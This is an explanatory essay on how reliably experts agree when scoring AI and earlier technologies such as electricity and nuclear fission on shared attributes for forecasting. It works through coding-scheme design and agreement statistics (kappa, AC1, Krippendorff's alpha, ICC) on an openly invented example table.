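# Inter-coder reliability when experts score AI and past technologies on shared attributes

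## Why forecasters score AI and past technologies on the same attributes

Inter-coder reliability is the degree to which people working separately from the same written rules give the same scores to the same things. Researchers check it when scores depend on human judgment, as when several teachers grade the same essays. Some forecasters compare AI with earlier technologies, such as electricity and nuclear fission, by scoring them all on the same attributes, then rely most on the history of the technologies that score most like AI. If two experts score the attributes differently, they can reach different forecasts from the same history.

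AI has no long track record, so forecasters look to a reference class, a group of similar past cases. The frequency of an outcome within that group is its base rate. An insurer pricing fire cover for a new house uses houses of similar age and material as the reference class, and few people dispute that choice. People disagree from the start about which past cases resemble AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and mentions that writers have also likened AI to fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain, among other things.

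*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares current AI policy proposals with the precedents they resemble. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A joint statement published by Mozilla calls for openness and broad access, the norms under which the internet developed. Others want to halt some lines of research, as geneticists did with some of their own experiments in the 1970s. Each proposal relies on a single precedent, which cannot show how often an outcome occurs.

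### Making a resemblance explicit

Calling AI "the new printing press" doesn't tell a forecaster which feature the two technologies are supposed to share. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) ask whether the comparison is about the scale on which texts spread, the disruption of established authorities on knowledge, or the speed of cultural change, since each reading carries a different historical lesson. They propose breaking a comparison into the human practice a technology acts on, the principle by which it organises its material in that practice, and the mechanism that carries out the principle. A card catalogue and a search engine share a principle, because both point the reader to a source, but their mechanisms differ. A language model serves the same practice, finding information, but its principle is different because it composes an answer instead of pointing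 to one.

Forecasters can compare AI with past technologies by scoring them all on the same attributes. An attribute is a property that every technology in the comparison has a score for, such as how many parts of the economy use it. A coder is the person or language model that assigns the scores by a written rule. Forecasters can use the scores to calculate how much each past technology differs from AI, and then to calculate a similarity-weighted base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome among past technologies, with those most like AI counting most. They then don't have to decide whether each technology is entirely in or out of the reference class. Scoring also lets critics dispute a particular score or the choice of a particular attribute.

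Many historical comparisons don't require scoring AI and past technologies on shared attributes. Hatz finds that authors use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what failed, and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb. Differences can also be instructive, as when the difference between uranium and software explains why a copy of the nuclear inspectorate would struggle. But using a base rate means applying a frequency from old cases to a new one, which is justified only if the cases are alike in ways that bear on the outcome.

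### Reliability and validity

Coders who agree may still be wrong. Reliability concerns only whether they give the same scores, while validity is the degree to which a score captures the intended property. Suppose the internet's early engineers had rated its danger to public safety from 1 to 7. They would very likely all have given it a 1 or 2. Vermeer notes that such risks were largely unforeseen at the start, and that concerns about critical infrastructure arose only much later. The panel's reliability would have been close to perfect but its scores badly wrong, and adding more engineers who thought the same way would not have helped.

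Conversely, coders with poor reliability can produce an average with good validity, which is easiest to see when there is a record to check it against. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economics paper, reports that 39 to 45 percent of adults were using generative AI five to six years after its first usable product. Suppose four coders who had never seen this figure guessed 22, 61, 33 and 52 percent. Their average is 42, inside the measured range, but a forecaster who had hired only one of them would have missed that range by 6 to 17 points.

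For many attributes of AI, especially those concerning its eventual effects, nobody has a record of this kind. Without one, researchers can test only whether coders agree. That test is still useful because two coders who give different scores under the same rule cannot both be right.

### A six-technology example

The table below contains invented scores for use in later calculations. Four coders scored six technologies on "breadth of use" from 1 to 7, where 7 is the broadest.

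| Technology | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Coder 3 | Coder 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Nuclear fission | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Printing press | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.00 |
| Recombinant DNA | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.00 |
| AI | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5.00 |

AI and the printing press have the same average score, but few coders scored them equally. Coders 1 and 3 each give AI the same score as electricity. Coder 2 gives AI the same score as the printing press, but also the same score as recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Coder 4 scores AI the same as nuclear fission and recombinant DNA, three points below the printing press. A forecaster who used only one coder's scores would therefore study different historical cases depending on the coder.

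AI's scores run from 3 to 7, while no other row spans more than two points. With only four scores, this wider spread may be due to chance, since in most tables of this size some row will be the widest by luck alone. Electricity's scores are also close to the top of the scale, which leaves coders who think highly of it no room to differ.

If the scatter in AI's scores is real, it may mean that AI does not belong among the historical cases. It may also mean that the coders scored different things, with Coder 1 perhaps considering what AI could become and Coder 4 the products that people use today. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes over whether AI will transform society rest mainly on rival views of how technology changes over the long run, including the proper time frame for a prediction and the path that development tends to follow. If so, the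 scatter could reflect the coders' views of technological change more than any property of AI. This explanation also has to account for why the same coders agree about electricity, presumably because its history has already settled most of what they might have argued over.

### Published comparisons and their coders

To answer either question, researchers would need real scores from several coders for both AI and past technologies. No published study appears to provide such scores along with a measure of agreement between the coders, though several works provide some of this data.

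Vermeer's report comes closest in form. In one table, Vermeer marks nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four attributes: security or safety risks, dual use (civilian and military), high barriers to competing in development, and physical assets that someone can control. Nuclear technology gets "yes" on all four. Encryption gets "yes" for risk and dual use and "no" for the other two. The entry for the internet's barriers is "decreasing over time" rather than "yes" or "no". Vermeer is the sole author, so the table has one coder. Two RAND colleagues reviewed the report, but it contains no second set of scores. The table has no column for AI. Vermeer compares AI with each technology in the text instead, and treats several of AI's values, such as the resources a newcomer needs, as dependent on how AI develops.

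A second coder could well have filled in Vermeer's table differently. Vermeer marks genetic engineering "no" on dual use, and explains in a note that the entries describe the period of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on restrictions for recombinant DNA research. The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Harvard report by Allen and Chan, counts biotechnology among four earlier cases of transformative military technology. Both reports may be right about the decades they describe. But Vermeer classes AI as dual-use, so a forecaster who follows the Harvard report would judge genetic engineering more similar to AI than one who follows Vermeer's.

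Economists usually compare AI with past technologies through the idea of a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives such technologies three traits: broad applicability, continuous improvement, and strong complementarities with other innovations. It names the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples, and judges that AI also has all three traits. These scores are the paper's own judgment, not the work of independent coders. They are of little use for weighting, because every technology scores the same and so they don't show which one AI most resembles. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) compares degrees, also without independent coders, and describes AI as spreading much faster than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, and through virtually all industries from the outset.

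Comparing technologies using records instead of coders' scores still requires judgment in choosing the milestones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* places electricity, the personal computer, the internet and AI on a common timeline, with milestones for the breakthrough, the first usable product and the mass standard. The internet took until its fifth year to reach about the same level of home adoption as generative AI, the personal computer until its 22nd and electric service until its 26th. The paper takes GPT-2, a text generator from February 2019, as AI's first usable product. A coder who chose ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would cut AI's time to that level from five or six years to about two or three. The units also differ, because the figure for AI counts adults who use it and the figures for the other technologies count households that have them.

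The forecaster Nate Silver and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have scored technologies on the same scale. In *On the Edge*, Silver proposed a Technological Richter Scale with ten levels of impact on society, each ten times greater than the one below. Silver puts cars, electricity and the internet at 8 and the printing press and nuclear weapons at 9, and reserves 10 for a technology that opens a new epoch, such as an AI that takes control from humans. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Mowshowitz disputes some of these scores, giving blockchain a low 6 at best where Silver puts it in the 7s. Mowshowitz gives AI at least an 8 even if models stopped improving, about 8.5 with the refinements that seemed certain to follow, and 10 if substantially stronger models arrived.

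The two coders, Silver and Mowshowitz, were not independent, because Mowshowitz could see Silver's placings and rescored only some of them. The scale also has a drawback for anyone who wants a base rate, because it rates impact, which is often what the forecaster is trying to predict. A forecaster who uses impact to choose which past technologies to compare with AI has already assumed the answer.

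Large panels have also scored emerging technologies, but they have not scored past ones. For the World Economic Forum's *Understanding the Technology Risks Landscape* (2017), respondents assessed twelve emerging technologies, including biotechnologies, geoengineering and a combined entry for "artificial intelligence and robotics". The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) reports that almost 750 people completed the survey, while a World Economic Forum press release (2016) gives a figure of nearly 900 experts. The World Economic Forum's *Do you understand the risks of technological progress?* (2017) reports that scores ran from 1 to 7 and averaged 5.6 for benefits and 3.8 for negative consequences across all twelve technologies. AI scored above average on both.

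This is the closest real equivalent to the invented table, but it doesn't show how widely the scores varied. A high average for AI could come from a panel that largely agreed or from one split between enthusiasts and doubters, and the published chapter gives no agreement statistic to distinguish them. The chapter does report that respondents tended to be least confident in their assessments of technologies they considered above average in risk and below average in benefits, a group that did not include AI.

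The psychometric model, a questionnaire method from risk psychology, could cover old and new technologies together. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) used it to compare how academic AI experts and the general public see AI, and cites earlier applications to nuclear energy, gene technology and genetically modified food. These were separate studies, so if AI's ratings varied more in one than nuclear energy's did in another, the cause might be the technology, but it might as easily be the respondents, the question wording or the year of the survey.

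## What a coding scheme must settle before experts can agree

In the invented table, Coder 1 gave AI a 7 for breadth of use and Coder 4 gave it a 3, possibly because one scored future systems and the other scored today's products. A coding scheme is meant to prevent such mix-ups with written rules for what every coder should score, as of what date, on what scale and from what evidence. According to *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), different observers who apply such rules to the same things should produce the same data, within a tolerable margin of error. If they don't, some coders may have been careless, or the rules may have left open a question that each coder answered on their own.

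### The parts of a scheme

The designer of a scheme must first specify what coders will score. "AI" could mean language models, all of machine learning, or systems that nobody has built yet. Older technologies can be just as ambiguous. Nuclear fission covers both reactors and bombs, and a coder thinking of reactors will score its breadth differently from one thinking of bombs. Similarly, credit cards may or may not include debit cards. Mowshowitz thinks Silver underrates credit cards, but he is confident of this only if debit cards count too. Hayes and Krippendorff also require the items scored to be independent. A list with separate entries for computers and the internet arguably fails that requirement, since coders will attribute much of the same activity to both.

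The scheme must also set the date at which each technology is scored. Vermeer scored genetic engineering as it stood around 1975, which is why it got a "no" for dual use. A forecaster can compare technologies on one calendar date, but this sets more than a century of electrification against a few years of generative AI. Comparing them at the same age is fairer to AI, but coders then need to agree on a start year for each technology. If the scheme sets no date, coders will probably score electricity in its mature form and AI in whatever form they have in mind.

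The definition of each attribute needs as much care. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-coding program, Krippendorff observes that even the concept of colour changes with context, from the sky to traffic lights to political parties. Breadth of use might likewise mean the number of diseases a drug treats or the number of industries that use a machine. Krippendorff asks for written definitions with examples, and for attributes that are conceptually independent. If coders let a technology's importance influence their scores for breadth, and the scheme also scores importance, then importance counts twice when the forecaster calculates similarity.

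Each level of the scale needs an anchor, a description of when to use it. The levels must not overlap, and every case must fall into one of them. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers judged 40 newspaper articles about a political race, rating the challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Most of their disagreements were between adjacent levels, as one would expect when only the word "somewhat" separates two of them.

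Coders also need to have the same evidence and find the relevant parts of it. Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, had five people classify 21 published papers on conservation management by 23 variables. Simple mistakes, such as overlooked text and wrong code numbers, caused more disagreement than differences of interpretation. The coders largely agreed on whether a paper had tested how sensitive its results were to its assumptions, but they often disagreed on the type of test because the relevant remarks were scattered through the paper. Giving every coder the same short dossier on each technology, with a cut-off date, would reduce such errors. But experts know things that are not in the dossier, which is usually why a forecaster hires them. Krippendorff wants coders to work from the written instructions alone, so the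 designer could ask experts to write down any outside facts they relied on.

Finally, the designer must allow for missing scores. "Not applicable" means that the attribute doesn't apply to a technology, while "unknown" means that it applies but the evidence doesn't settle the score. Coders who have neither option may choose the middle of the scale, and a 4 that means "no idea" will then look like moderate breadth. Coders can't resolve every unknown through discussion. For example, one paper that Beher and colleagues used mentioned waterbirds in its introduction without making clear whether the study covered them.

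Counting "unknown" as one more category can make a scheme look more reliable than it is. Using simulations, *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a category for missing data can inflate Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement. This is probably because coders easily agree that an answer is missing, and kappa includes that agreement along with agreement on harder judgments. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure, can be calculated from tables with gaps, so researchers can leave unknown scores blank. They should still report how many blanks each technology has, because if AI has the most, its remaining scores come from the coders who felt sure enough to give one.

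### From pilot to final scores

Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media, follows a standard sequence. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, followed it when they coded 200 published studies. They drafted their rules, applied them independently to six articles, discussed the disagreements and revised the rules. They repeated this several times, until they believed any competent, trained coder could use the rules, and then ran a formal pilot test. Two of them then coded 128 of the 200 articles separately, and they calculated agreement for each variable.

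Coders can discuss their scores in the early rounds, because those rounds are meant to improve the rules. In the formal tests, Lombard and colleagues want coders to work "without consultation or guidance". Researchers first measure agreement, then settle the remaining differences by majority vote, random choice, an expert tie-breaker or discussion. Lombard and colleagues also warn against reporting one overall figure for all variables. Experts might agree well on how many industries use a technology but hardly at all on how easily a government could control it, and an average would hide this difference.

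Lombard and colleagues suggest about 30 items for a pilot, and at least 50 items or a tenth of the full sample for the main test. A comparison of AI with past technologies may include only 20 cases, too few to follow all of this advice. The forecaster could train coders on technologies outside the comparison, such as the telegraph and refrigeration, and leave AI until the final round, because experts who have already argued about AI's score in training can't score it independently afterwards.

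Measured agreement varies by luck from one test to the next, so a team that keeps testing until it passes will tend to report a lucky result. Conry-Murray and colleagues found in simulations that repeated tests can inflate kappa, and they offer a template for registering the procedure in advance. They also examined 200 psychology articles that used human coding. Of these, 79 percent included the agreement statistic, but only 36 percent included a coding manual, so readers of the rest could not see exactly what the coders had agreed on.

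### Why agreement reached by discussion is not reliability

Suppose the four coders who gave AI 7, 4, 6 and 3 meet and all settle on 5. They now agree perfectly, but their scores are no longer independent and are closer to one observation than to four. Their agreement doesn't show whether four other experts using the same rules would also arrive at 5. Another panel might settle on 3 because its most persuasive member favored that score.

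Krippendorff warns that when coders discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle their doubts by consensus, their agreement becomes deceptively high and no longer indicates that others could replicate the scores. Choosing coders who know each other well has a similar effect, as does thorough but undocumented training. This matters for panels on AI, where experts from the same laboratory or intellectual circle may share assumptions that the written rules don't contain.

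Beher and colleagues conclude that discussion between coders improves both reliability and validity. In their study, average agreement rose from 45 to 88 percent after the coders talked, mostly because they corrected mistakes. Eight variables that would have failed a kappa-based test ended above 90 percent agreement. The case for validity is good, since a coder who takes into account a sentence they had overlooked will usually give a better score.

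The case for reliability is weaker, partly because neither agreement nor the error rate improved over the six rounds of coding, each of which began with independent scoring. If the discussions had made the rules clearer, the later rounds should have begun with fewer disagreements. A new panel with the same rules would therefore probably start nearer 45 percent agreement than 88. Deference to Beher, who had coded the full collection of papers and led the discussions, may also have raised the final figure, though the four paid students were told repeatedly that they did not have to agree.

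Researchers can catch some mistakes without any discussion by asking overlapping questions. Beher and colleagues did this, so a coder who named a type of socio-economic objective without ticking the box for its presence had evidently made a mistake. A scheme for technologies could ask for both the number of industries and the level that number implies. If the two don't match, the coder can correct the entry before seeing anyone else's scores.

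### A rubric for breadth of use

Suppose a forecaster pilots the vague rubric in the table below, gets scores as scattered as those for AI were, and then replaces the rubric's anchors with ones based on things that can be counted.

| Level | Vague anchor | Countable anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardly used | 0 industries |
| 2 | Used in a few specialised areas | 1–2 industries |
| 3 | Used in some areas | 3–5 industries |
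| 4 | Moderately widespread | 6–9 industries |
| 5 | Widespread | 10–13 industries |
| 6 | Very widespread | 14–17 industries |
| 7 | Used almost everywhere | 18–20 industries |

Coders score the countable version by taking a printed list of 20 industries and counting those in which at least one in ten American firms used the technology in their own work on the scoring date. A firm counts as a user if the technology is built into other equipment or software it uses, but not if it only buys goods made with the technology.

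Two coders who have the same 12 industries in mind could choose "moderately widespread" and "widespread" under the vague rubric because they use the scale differently. Both must give a 5 under the countable rubric. The scoring date stops one coder from rating future AI while another rates current products. The one-in-ten threshold settles whether a few experimental users are enough, and the score no longer depends on how much a coder thinks the technology matters.

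Coders can still disagree about facts. If one believes that 8 industries pass the threshold and another believes that 12 do, they can now look for a survey that settles it. There may be no good survey for electricity in 1900, and there can't be one yet for AI in 2040, so coders would have to estimate the counts, but they would at least be estimating the same thing. The forecaster should also keep the raw counts, since 13 and 14 industries are almost the same but fall into different levels.

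Countable anchors can also produce agreement on the wrong score. Few firms outside publishing ran a printing press, so the press would get about a 2, although its average in the invented table was 5. Coders might all agree on that 2 and still miss the spread of printed books through nearly every trade. The forecaster could change the rule so that buying a technology's products counts as use. But then every firm that bought electricity from a nuclear plant would count as a user of fission, and fission could move from near the bottom of the scale to the top. The choice between these rules depends on which kind of breadth affects the outcome the forecaster wants to predict, which can't be determined by measuring agreement.

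### The Technological Richter Scale as a coding scheme

Expert panels have used Silver's Technological Richter Scale to rate AI, so it matters whether the scale works as a coding scheme. The table summarises its levels as Mowshowitz quotes them from Silver's book.

| Level | Description | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone uses but never spreads | A family's way of brining chicken |
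| 3 | An idea on the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A commercial sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Disruption of a field, with some wider effects | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
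| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

The lower levels of Silver's scale work fairly well because coders can check whether an invention has a patent or whether anyone has paid for it. Coders have no comparable test from level 6 upwards, where nearly every technology that a forecaster would compare with AI belongs. The scale rises in tenfold steps of impact, but it doesn't define impact in any unit, such as lives, money or hours of work.

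Silver also makes each level about ten times rarer than the one below, and describes the upper levels by rank within a year, a decade or a century. Magnitude and rarity can conflict. Two inventions could have equal effects on society, even though one came from a decade full of breakthroughs and the other from a quiet decade. A coder who goes by magnitude must give them the same score, but one who goes by rank could give the invention from the quiet decade a 7 and the other a 6, because the other was never among the leading inventions of its time.

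Examples are the main anchors in the upper half of the scale. To score a new technology at 7, a coder has to judge that its impact is similar to that of credit cards or social media, which helps only if coders agree on the impact of credit cards. Mowshowitz accepts a 7 for credit cards but considers an 8 plausible. Two people could therefore agree that an invention matters as much as credit cards and still score it a level apart. The scale also allows decimals, and a score such as 6.8 suggests more precision than the descriptions can support.

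Fire, agriculture and the printing press are at 9 for what they did to the course of history. Silver calls nuclear weapons, also at 9, an odd case and justifies their score in terms of expected value, because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. A coder who counts possible catastrophe could give AI a very high score now, much higher than a coder who counts only realised effects would.

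The scale also doesn't specify the date at which to judge a technology's impact. Mowshowitz scores AI at a minimum of 8 but concedes that it has not yet mattered as much as the technologies at level 7, so the score describes eventual impact. Experts who scored present impact could therefore differ by more than a level from those who scored eventual impact, even if they all agreed on what AI has done so far and what it will do.

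Silver and Mowshowitz also disagree about existing technologies. Silver ranks blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, above the microwave oven, which gets a 6. Mowshowitz thinks blockchain is no more important than the microwave. Their scores for blockchain differ by roughly a full level, or about tenfold in impact. Uncertainty about future AI can't explain this gap, though they may have given different weight to what blockchain might still become.

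Mowshowitz supports the lower score with a reader poll, in which blockchain lost badly to several technologies at level 6. Microwaves then lost to technologies at level 7. Such polls can rank technologies, but they don't show how far apart they are. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that microwaves had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, and compares it with a total market value for cryptocurrencies of $2 trillion. On a scale with tenfold steps, that ratio is only about a third of a level. Mowshowitz argues that the true gap is larger, because microwaves have other benefits and the market value is inflated. But the value of time saved over decades and the price of an asset on one day are different quantities, and Silver's scale doesn't specify which, if either, measures impact.

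### Scores built on physical quantities

In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) instead evaluated hazards on quantitative physical, biological and social descriptors. They called the resulting profile of each hazard its hazardousness. In pilot experiments, the profile appeared to capture much of what concerned lay people about hazards. That is some evidence of validity, but it doesn't show whether two analysts working separately would have built the same profile. The group published its definitions in a separate research report the same year, according to *Technological Hazards*, Clark University's bibliography of the group's work.

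In *Managing Technological Hazards*, Kates later summarised five characteristics that the group associated with extreme hazards: deliberate design to kill living things (chemical pesticides), delayed and long-lasting harm (asbestos), potential for catastrophe (jumbo jets), harm that occurs constantly and everywhere (motor vehicles), and possible damage on a global scale (acid rain).

This approach avoids the trouble Silver had with nuclear weapons. Jets and cars score high on different characteristics, so a coder doesn't have to combine a rare disaster and a steady toll into one number. Many of the quantities are also easy to check. To find how many people one crash could kill, two coders can look up the number of seats on the aircraft. For cars, they can look up annual road deaths, provided the scheme names the country and year.

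Physical descriptors are harder to apply to AI. A descriptor for how long a material stays harmful, as asbestos does in the lungs, would be marked "not applicable" for software. To score deaths per year, experts would need a rule for deciding whether AI caused a death or was merely in use at the time. Kates described even acid rain's capacity for global damage as not yet quantified, and considered the hazards of some technologies intrinsically harder to predict than those of others. A forecaster who borrowed this scheme might therefore find that experts agree closely on jets and pesticides but mostly guess or leave blanks for AI.

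## How agreement among coders is calculated

Once several coders have applied a scheme, researchers can choose from many formulas to calculate how closely their scores match, and the choice greatly affects the result. For the five past technologies in the invented table, standard formulas give results from 0.16 to 0.95.

### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of comparisons in which two coders gave the same score. Four coders form six pairs, so scoring five technologies gives 30 comparisons. The two scores are identical in 10 of these, or 33 percent. They are one point apart in 18 more, so agreement within one point is 93 percent. The two exceptions are a 4 and a 6 for the printing press and a 5 and a 3 for cryptography.

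Percent agreement works with any kind of score, and James (2026) considers it a useful baseline in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research. But it does not correct for agreement by chance. Two coders who choose at random between "yes" and "no" will agree half the time. On a seven-level scale, coders choosing at random would give the same score one time in seven and scores within one point of each other 39 percent of the time.

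### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders exceed the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Chance agreement is what the two coders would reach if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as they actually did. Kappa suits unordered categories, such as "civilian" and "military".

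*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. One observer uses the label 1 twice and the other four times. By chance, both would choose 1 in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent of cases and 0 in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent, for a total of 56 percent. Their kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09, which means they agree only slightly more often than two people guessing at those rates.

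Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two coders and calculates chance agreement from how often all the coders together used each category. For the five technologies, chance agreement is 21 percent and kappa is 0.16. Kappa is this low because the formula counts any difference between scores as complete disagreement. Coders 1 and 2 never differ by more than one point on these technologies, but they match exactly only on electricity, and their Cohen's kappa is 0.05. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance between scores, the weighted kappa for these two coders is 0.84.

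Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. It keeps kappa's formula but changes the estimate of chance agreement. To estimate chance agreement, researchers take the share p of all scores in each category, add up p(1 − p) over the categories, and divide by the number of categories minus one. For a yes-or-no question, this comes to 2p(1 − p). If half the answers are "yes", chance agreement is 50 percent under both kappa and AC1. If 90 percent are "yes", chance agreement is 82 percent under kappa but 18 percent under AC1. The idea behind the lower figure is that coders who nearly always choose the same category are probably recognising it, not guessing. For the five technologies, AC1 is 0.23. Like kappa, AC1 is designed for unordered categories, and a weighted version, AC2, handles ordered ones.

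### The kappa paradox

Because kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently, they can give very different results for the same coders. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists judged every criticism independently. In 84.7 percent of 568 cases, they agreed on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct. Kappa was 0.12, or "slight" agreement on a commonly used scale, while AC1 was 0.81, or "almost perfect" agreement.

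Researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It arises when nearly all answers fall into one category, as they did here because the scientists accepted most criticisms. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 83 percent under kappa and 20 percent under AC1.

The low kappa isn't just an artefact, because the scientists rarely agreed on which criticisms were unsound. If the two scientists in each pair rejected criticisms about equally often, the figures imply that both accepted about 470 criticisms, they split on 87, and both rejected only about 11. So when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about one time in five.

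For AI reviewers' criticisms, agreement was only slightly higher, at 87.6 percent, but kappa was 0.47. By the same arithmetic, both scientists rejected about 25 of the 340 criticisms, so they identified errors much more consistently. AC1 rose only from 0.81 to 0.84. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because their answers were skewed, but they also published kappa and percent agreement, which readers need in order to see this difference.

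Kappa can be very low despite high agreement, and in extreme cases it can't be calculated. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.027. On five others every rater gave the same answer every time, so chance agreement was 100 percent and kappa was zero divided by zero. The same would happen if coders answered "yes" for every technology on the three traits of a general-purpose technology. They would agree completely, but their answers wouldn't show that they could recognise a "no".

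### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how much different coders' scores for the same technology differ. Expected disagreement is how much scores differ when drawn at random from the whole table, regardless of coder or technology. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when observed disagreement equals expected disagreement.

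Researchers can use alpha with any number of coders, with missing scores, and with several kinds of data, provided they choose a suitable measure of the difference between two scores. For unordered categories, any two different scores count as equally far apart. On an interval scale, where each step is the same size, the difference is squared, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. For one table of scores from four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 when the scores are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as interval data. The difference is much larger for the five technologies, where alpha is 0.20 when the scores are treated as unordered categories and 0.82 as interval data.

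The interval version suits a forecaster who will later calculate distances between technologies, because those calculations also treat a step from 2 to 3 as equal to a step from 6 to 7. If every coder has scored every technology, this version reduces to comparing two variances, because the average squared difference between two members of any set of numbers is twice the set's variance. The variance is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by one less than the count. For example, the printing press has scores of 5, 4, 5 and 6. The squared differences for its six pairs add up to 8 and average 1.33, and the variance is half that, 0.67.

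Observed disagreement is therefore twice the average within-technology variance, which is the variance of different coders' scores for a single technology. Expected disagreement is twice the variance of all the scores in the table. The twos cancel, leaving:

alpha = 1 − (mean within-technology variance / total variance of all scores)

The within-technology variances are 0.25 for electricity, 0.25 for nuclear fission, 0.67 for the printing press, 0.33 for recombinant DNA and 0.67 for cryptography. Their mean is 0.43, and the variance of all 20 scores is 2.36. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.43/2.36, or 0.82.

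### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the technologies. Researchers split the variance into parts and count whatever doesn't come from the technologies as error, without a separate term for chance agreement.

James lists six common forms, which differ in two respects. The first number in the name describes the coders. In ICC(1), different coders may score different items. In ICC(2), the same coders score everything and stand for a larger pool of possible coders, while in ICC(3) they are the only coders of interest. The second number shows whether the result describes one coder's scores or the average of several. ICC(2,1) suits a crossed design, a study in which every coder scores every technology, when the forecaster wants to know how well another expert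 from the same pool would do:

ICC(2,1) = technology variance / (technology variance + coder variance + residual variance)

Coder variance measures how much some coders score everything higher than others do. Residual variance is the remaining scatter. For the five technologies, the estimated variances are 2.27 for technologies, −0.08 for coders and 0.51 for the residual. The coder estimate is negative, which a true variance can't be, because the coders' averages (between 4.2 and 4.6) are closer together than expected from the residual scatter. The three estimates add up to 2.70, so ICC(2,1) is 2.27/2.70, or 0.84.

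ICC(3,1) leaves out variance between coders' average scores, so it does not reflect whether one coder scores consistently higher or lower than the rest. If Coder 4 had given all five technologies two points less, ICC(2,1) would fall to 0.66, but ICC(3,1) would stay at 0.82 because the gaps between that coder's scores would not change. A researcher who reports "the ICC" without naming the form may therefore hide a large disagreement.

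| Measure | Suitable scores | What counts as chance or error | Five past technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Any | Nothing | 33% |
| Agreement within one point | Ordered levels | Nothing | 93% |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Agreement if coders kept their pooled category rates but scored at random | 0.16 |
| AC1 | Unordered categories | A lower estimate, which shrinks as scores concentrate in one category | 0.23 |
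| Alpha, interval version | Numerical scores | Differences between scores drawn from the whole table | 0.82 |
| ICC(2,1) | Numerical scores | Variance from coders and residual scatter | 0.84 |
| ICC(2,4) | Averages of four coders | The same, reduced by averaging | 0.95 |

These results vary mainly because the measures treat near misses differently. Exact agreement, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 give no credit for near misses, while alpha and the ICC give a great deal, because a one-point gap is small compared with the four-point difference between the average scores for electricity and fission. Alpha and ICC(2,1) differ slightly because alpha's formula pools all 20 scores, although they describe only five technologies. The ICC's formula treats the five as a sample from a larger population and allows for that population probably being more varied. The difference between the two results shrinks as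 the number of technologies grows.

### Averaging several coders

The highest figure in the table, 0.95, describes the average of four coders. If coders make independent errors, some will score too high and others too low, and averaging will cancel part of the error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the effect. If r is the reliability of a single coder, the reliability of the average of k coders is:

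k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.84 and k = 4, this is 3.36/3.52, or 0.95.

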